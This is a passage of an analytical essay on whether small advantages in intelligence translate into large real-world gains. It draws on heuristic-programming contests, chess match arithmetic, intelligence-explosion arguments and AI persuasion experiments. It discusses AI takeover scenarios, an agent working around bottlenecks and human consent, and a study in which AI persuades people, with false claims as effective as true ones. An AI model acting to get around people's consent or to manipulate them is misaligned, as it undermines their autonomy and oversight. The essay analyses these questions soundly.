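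A ceiling measured on one task applies only to that task, and the drawn tours suit human vision unusually well. People would probably do much worse with a table of arbitrary distances. For 20 cities, the table has 190 entries and shows neither an outline nor clusters, and nobody can draw an accurate map from it. The visual strategies still work when the task changes in some ways, though. Walwyn and Navarro found in 2010 that people also come close to the shortest tour when distances are measured along a grid of streets.

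The experimental instances are also small. The excess length rises from about 1% at 10 cities to about 11% at 120, and no experiment has measured it for the 81,998 South Korean bars. At two seconds per bar, a person would need more than 45 hours without a break to draw one tour. In an hour, Helsgaun's program found a tour within 0.09% of the shortest.

That program also changes the baseline, because a company planning deliveries can run a heuristic people have already written instead of relying on a dispatcher's judgement. For a standard travelling salesman problem on a map, a superhuman mind may then be able to shorten the route by only a tenth of a per cent. The possible improvement could be much larger on problems that have no good program, where the relevant human skill is writing heuristics.

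### Contests in writing heuristics

AtCoder, a Japanese company, holds contests in which participants write programs to find good solutions to a new optimisation problem. In one, the program had to choose a fixed number of deliveries on a map and find a short route that reached each pickup point before its destination. A program usually has between 2 and 10 seconds per instance. Participants have about four hours in short contests and one or two weeks in long ones. Even the organisers don't know the best possible results, and participants who keep working after a contest often beat the winning score.

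*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 40 past contests and rates each result on a scale similar to Elo, on which participants average 1,260. Among language models that did not revise their programs for a better score, OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 1,044. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 1,520 when it spent four hours testing and revising its programs, which put it in the top 22% of regular participants.

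o4-mini did better in short contests, where it averaged 1,677, than in long ones, where it averaged 1,307. Imajuku and colleagues attribute its strength in short contests partly to volume, since it wrote more than 100 programs per problem. The long contests were not an even match, though. People had worked on those problems for a week or two, while o4-mini still had only four hours.

o4-mini's results were also erratic. It scored at least 1,600 on 32.5% of problems, compared with 56% for participants with similar contest ratings, but it reached 2,400 slightly more often than they did. AtCoder's ratings reward occasional high scores without penalising low ones, so o4-mini's rating, in the top 12%, overstates its ability.

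ALE-Agent, which the company Sakana AI built for these contests, writes about 1,000 programs per problem. In May 2025 it came 21st in a live contest with about 1,000 human participants, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. That December it won a four-hour contest against 804 people. The task was to plan production with machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on.

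Sakana AI reports that ALE-Agent's main advantage was that it could rebuild large parts of a plan at once, which helped it escape plans that no small change could improve. The contest's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had expected the problem to be difficult for language models. After reading the logs, he thought people still reasoned more accurately but couldn't match the program's number of trials. ALE-Agent ranked 66th among active participants across all its contests, so this victory was well above its usual level.

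### The finals of 2025 and 2026

AtCoder invites its 12 best heuristic programmers to an annual final. In 2025 an OpenAI model competed on its own for ten hours under the same rules and finished second, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. The winner was Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). He scored about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, a lead of 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

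The 2026 final set one problem over two days. Contestants had to place mirrors, beam splitters and absorbers on a 20 × 20 stage to produce 100 different levels of brightness, with at most 200 changes to the parts. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who won the contest and beat OpenAI's system, but nobody did. The Korean journalist 안 reports in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?* that OpenAI's system scored close to the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best person's score.

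Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people. In a separate division for problems with efficient exact solutions, the system solved all five, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

On the stage problem, the world's best heuristic programmers therefore earned at most about a seventh of the available points. The drawn tours, where people came within 10% of the best result, were a poor guide to how well they would do here. But the AI's lighting was not necessarily seven times as accurate, because a small error in brightness can lose a contestant most of the points, depending on how the judges score errors. The two finals also had different problems and scoring rules, so we can't use them to tell how fast the systems improved.

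### Quality, speed and cost

Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score in 2026, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. If three more days were enough, the AI would have been about two and a half times as fast as the best people, but its result would not have been beyond their ability. A contest with a deadline can't separate speed from ability, because a contestant who is only slower also submits a worse program.

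The cost of using AI depends on the level of skill required. Revising programs with o4-mini cost about $7 per problem in 2025, or less than $2 per hour, and produced better results than most regular participants. ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to two language models during its four-hour victory that December. This cost about $1,300, or $325 per hour, which is more than most programmers earn. OpenAI's 2026 system also used extra computation during the finals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), so its first place doesn't show that it was cheaper than the people it beat.

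Once someone has written a good heuristic, it runs in seconds and works equally well whether a person or a machine uses it. Publishing a better heuristic for a common problem can thus raise the human baseline too. The low price of an AI-written program matters more for a problem that only one factory has, as it does for SAT solvers that serve a single family of formulas.

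## What a small advantage in problem-solving is worth

On standard routing problems, existing programs already come within about a tenth of a per cent of the shortest tour, so even a perfect solver could shorten the tour only slightly. The argument from exponential difficulty needs two more premises to conclude from this that superhuman intelligence would matter little. The first is that a slightly better solution brings only a slightly larger reward, and the second is that slightly larger rewards make little difference over time.

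### From one game to a match

Branwen attacks both premises in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, partly with an example from chess. In 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. That gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. Branwen treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game and works out how often Komodo would win a match of five. If q is the chance of losing a game and p is 1 − q, Komodo loses the match with probability

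10q³p² + 5q⁴p + q⁵

The three terms are the probabilities that Komodo loses three, four and all five games. With q = 0.06 they add up to about 0.002, so Komodo wins 99.8% of matches. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* rates the best programs above 3600. Against a program rated 3600, Carlsen would win about one match in 26,000 by the same calculation.

The calculation ignores draws, which count as half a point. A score of 94% could also mean that Komodo wins 88% of games, draws 12% and never loses. It would then fail to win a match only if it drew all five games, about once in 40,000 matches. In a closer contest, a player who scores 55% by winning 10% of games and drawing the rest would tie 59% of five-game matches.

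A lead of 476 points is hardly a small advantage, though. The table shows what smaller ones are worth, again without draws:

| Chance of winning one game | Match of 5 games | Match of 101 games | Match of 1,001 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 64% | 75% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

The better player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. A player with half the edge therefore needs about four times as many games to be equally likely to come out ahead. This holds only if the games are independent. KataGo lost game after game because of its blind spot for circular groups, and a longer match would not have helped.

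### Rank and margin

An athlete who wins by a hundredth of a second takes the whole prize. The reward in such a contest depends on rank, so the premise that slightly better work earns slightly more is false for the competitors. Slightly better work can still be worth only slightly more to everyone else, because the prize is the same size whoever wins.

A firm's profit often depends on how much better it is than its rivals, as well as on whether it is better. Suppose a contract would cost one haulier $100,000 to carry out and a rival $99,000. The rival wins by bidding just under $100,000, but makes a profit of only about $1,000.

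Branwen's example of a shipping company depends on thin profit margins, which magnify small savings, but the gain can still be small. If a company spends $97 for every $100 it earns, cutting its costs by 1% raises its profit from $3 to $3.97, an increase of almost a third. Cutting them by 0.1%, which is about as much as it could still save by improving on a good routing program, raises profit by only about 3%.

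### Thresholds and copies

Some tasks produce nothing of value until the last step is right. A proof that is missing a lemma doesn't establish its theorem, and a bridge that spans nine-tenths of a river carries no traffic. On such tasks, a solver that can manage one more step may go from failure to complete success.

Thresholds alone do not raise the average gain. Suppose one solver can handle problems up to size 100, a better one can handle problems up to size 105, and a thousand equally valuable problems have sizes spread evenly from 1 to 1,000. The better solver completes 105 of them instead of 100, a gain of 5%. It gains much more if valuable problems cluster just above size 100. Such clustering may be common in research, where people have already solved many of the problems within their reach.

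A small improvement is worth more when many people can copy it. If a company spends $10 million a year on transport, a method that cuts the bill by 0.1% saves it $10,000, which would hardly pay for a specialist's work. A thousand such companies would save $10 million a year with the same method, and somebody has to find it only once. Skill is also easy to copy in software, as Hertling pointed out about chess programs.

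But if every competitor has a copy, none of them gains an advantage over the others. The hauliers' customers would then get most of the benefit through lower prices. Copying therefore weakens the premise that the rewards are small for society as a whole, but strengthens it for a single owner trying to get ahead.

### Gains that an agent reinvests

A small advantage can become a large one when an agent can use each gain to produce the next. Suppose two companies reinvest all their profits, and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 11%. After ten years the faster one is about 9% larger, and after 77 years it is twice as large. If they grew by the same percentages each week instead, the faster one would be twice as large after 77 weeks. The value of a small advantage therefore depends on how many rounds of reinvestment fit into the time available.

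Gains also multiply when success depends on several factors. Branwen suggests that a scientist's output may be the product of motivation, intelligence, creativity and so on. If there are six such factors, improving each by 10% raises output by 77%.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much an agent gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent, for instance through better methods or more computing power. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, though he says he does not mean the comparison as an argument. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, one neutron starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − k) neutrons, or 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. If k is above 1, the chain keeps growing. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's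 team raised k to 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes until they stopped the reaction 28 minutes later, a 16,000-fold increase.

Yudkowsky describes three views of the corresponding number for intelligence:

- If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. An agent that invests an amount of work w gets back log(w), so a million units of work return 6 (with logarithms to base 10), and reinvesting those 6 raises the return to only 6.000003. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one.
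- If k is slightly above 1, as the steady growth of the world economy suggests, AI gradually speeds up that growth.
- If k is well above 1, an AI improves itself very quickly. Supporters of this view argue that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each advance in human ancestors' intelligence.

The first view starts from the argument that linear gains in performance take exponentially more computing. It also assumes that the agent can reinvest only this linear gain. But an agent reinvests money, computers and time, and a small improvement in performance may bring in a lot of these or almost none.

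There is some data on how fast such returns fall in research. According to figures Thorstad cites, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, while the industry kept doubling chip capacity on schedule.

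These figures support the premise that early gains don't automatically lead to ever-faster progress. In semiconductors, research productivity fell 18-fold over 43 years, so research effort had to grow by about 7% a year to sustain the same rate of progress. A researcher whose resources grew faster than that could still have accelerated.

### Long plans in a noisy world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI may greatly surpass people in many fields, but expect its advantage to shrink as plans get longer. They say an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. People can judge an engineer's design before anyone builds it, while a strategy for the next decade has to run for years before anyone knows whether it worked.

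Barak and Edelman's main reason is that events far in the future, like long-range weather, are unpredictable, so beyond some point extra calculation stops helping. They cite similar advice from forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who tells forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between.

Barak and Edelman also compare the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6, although those executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that leaders would come from the top 0.1% if processing information quickly were the key to leadership. They think companies are unlikely to be choosing badly, given what they pay their chief executives.

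The data are weak evidence about superhuman minds because they cover only the narrow range of human ability, and they show who became an executive but not how much better the cleverest executives did. However, executives' scores rose with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms in the comparison to 0.85 at the largest, which suggests that the skill has some value in these jobs.

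A small advantage will probably also help less with long plans because they can involve few major decisions. A chief executive who makes one major strategic choice every six years makes five in thirty years. In the table of matches, a player with a 55% chance of winning each game wins only 59% of five-game matches. A trader or an engineer who makes a thousand independent decisions with the same edge comes out ahead almost every time. But a long plan rarely consists of a single choice, and an executive who can change course every month has many more chances to use a small advantage.

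Barak and Edelman add that an AI with long-term goals would compete against people who have AI tools of their own, so its advantage should be measured against them rather than against unaided people. They also doubt that differences between individual minds explain human power. Modern people have much the same brains as hunter-gatherers had, and owe their greater power mostly to accumulated knowledge.

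This complicates an argument Branwen draws from animals. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, but doesn't seem 11 times as intelligent. People have 113 times as many as a cat, and by then each extra neuron presumably adds very little. Yet people, unlike cats, have remade the planet. Branwen concludes that steeply diminishing returns are compatible with enormous consequences. If Barak and Edelman are right, most of those consequences came from people building on one another's discoveries over many generations. Those gains still compounded, but that doesn't show that a slightly better individual mind would have achieved them alone.

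### Bottlenecks outside thought

Many projects depend on more than good decisions. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time and a machine thinks f times as fast as people do, the project takes

(1 − s) + s/f

of its former time. Suppose writing code is 30% of the work of bringing out a new program, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to use it. Tripling the speed of writing code shortens the project by 20%. Writing it instantly shortens the project by 30%. A large gain in one kind of output can thus produce a much smaller gain in finished products. If thinking were 90% of the work, a machine that thought instantly would finish ten times as fast.

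In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles, and that greater intelligence wouldn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations can save some time, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out, and somebody has to check them against real experiments. Kelly still expects AI to speed up discovery significantly.

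Yudkowsky points out that an intelligent agent, unlike uranium in a reactor when an engineer inserts a control rod, looks for a way around whatever is slowing it down. It might buy scarce materials from another supplier or run a hundred slow experiments in parallel. This helps less when it needs someone's consent. Barak and Edelman doubt that a company's board would blindly follow an AI's strategy if nobody could explain why it was good. They are also sceptical that superior intelligence would overcome such resistance, and mention how hard it is to talk a child out of a toy.

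### Tasks where people may be near the ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games are a misleading guide to other work. Machines beat people at chess largely through speed, which they think is irrelevant to most real work. In many other tasks, they argue, chance causes most of the errors, and trained people already do nearly as well as possible.

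They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks. The first is forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is persuading others to act against their own interests.

A common way of scoring forecasts shows what a ceiling set by chance looks like. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability f, the average squared error is

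p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The first term is due to chance and affects every forecaster equally. If p is 70%, even a perfect forecaster has an error of 0.21, while someone who says 60% has an error of 0.22. By this measure, the second forecaster does less than 5% worse than the perfect one.

In a betting market, the same difference can be worth a lot. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the market price is 60 cents. Someone who knows that the true probability is 70% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, or 17% of the stake. If they staked a quarter of their money on each bet, they would turn $1,000 into about $8,700 over 100 independent bets with the expected 70 wins. So even near the ceiling in accuracy, the remaining gap can be valuable. But it would soon lose its value if others had equally good forecasts. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten expects that traders with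 similar AI forecasters would immediately remove any profit.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that events have falsified, or soon will falsify, their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. A program that beats the average participant in a forecasting tournament has not refuted them, because their prediction was about trained people working in teams. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and will then become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. That could well be true of limits that come from weak methods, but self-improvement would not remove the error that is due to chance.

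### Experiments on persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since tested persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

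The human persuaders had strong incentives. Each group except the random online workers competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Many returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
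|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a tournament of online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

These results are evidence against the view that skilled people are already near the limit of persuasion. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. In a vote, a lead of a few points on the scale can matter much more than it appears to, because the outcome depends on how many people cross the threshold from opposition to support.

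The AI led because it wrote faster and at greater length. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Speed therefore mattered in this task, although Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed it as irrelevant to most tasks.

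The experiments also resemble the pattern behind the argument from exponential difficulty. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the unrestricted one made about 37 and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Across all the groups, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that trend continued, the next 4.2 points would take about 114 claims per conversation. The AI still had a clear lead over the best available people, despite steeply diminishing returns on effort. True and false claims were about equally persuasive.

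In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Donating cost people real money, but only a little, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests because people often give to charity willingly. These experiments therefore don't test their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

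The results come from paid volunteers who agreed to chat with a stranger by text. The human persuaders may also have been slower than they would be in normal work, because they were not allowed to paste prepared text. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to reach people and hold their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that for mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than the quality of the message. An AI that can hold many conversations at once has a further advantage over canvassers in reach, provided that messaging platforms give it access.

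In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated the policy proposals a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

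The advantage faded instead of compounding, which supports the premise that small rewards stay small, at least for a single conversation. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the advantage. A fading advantage can still decide an election if it lasts until polling day, and the charity kept the money people had already given.
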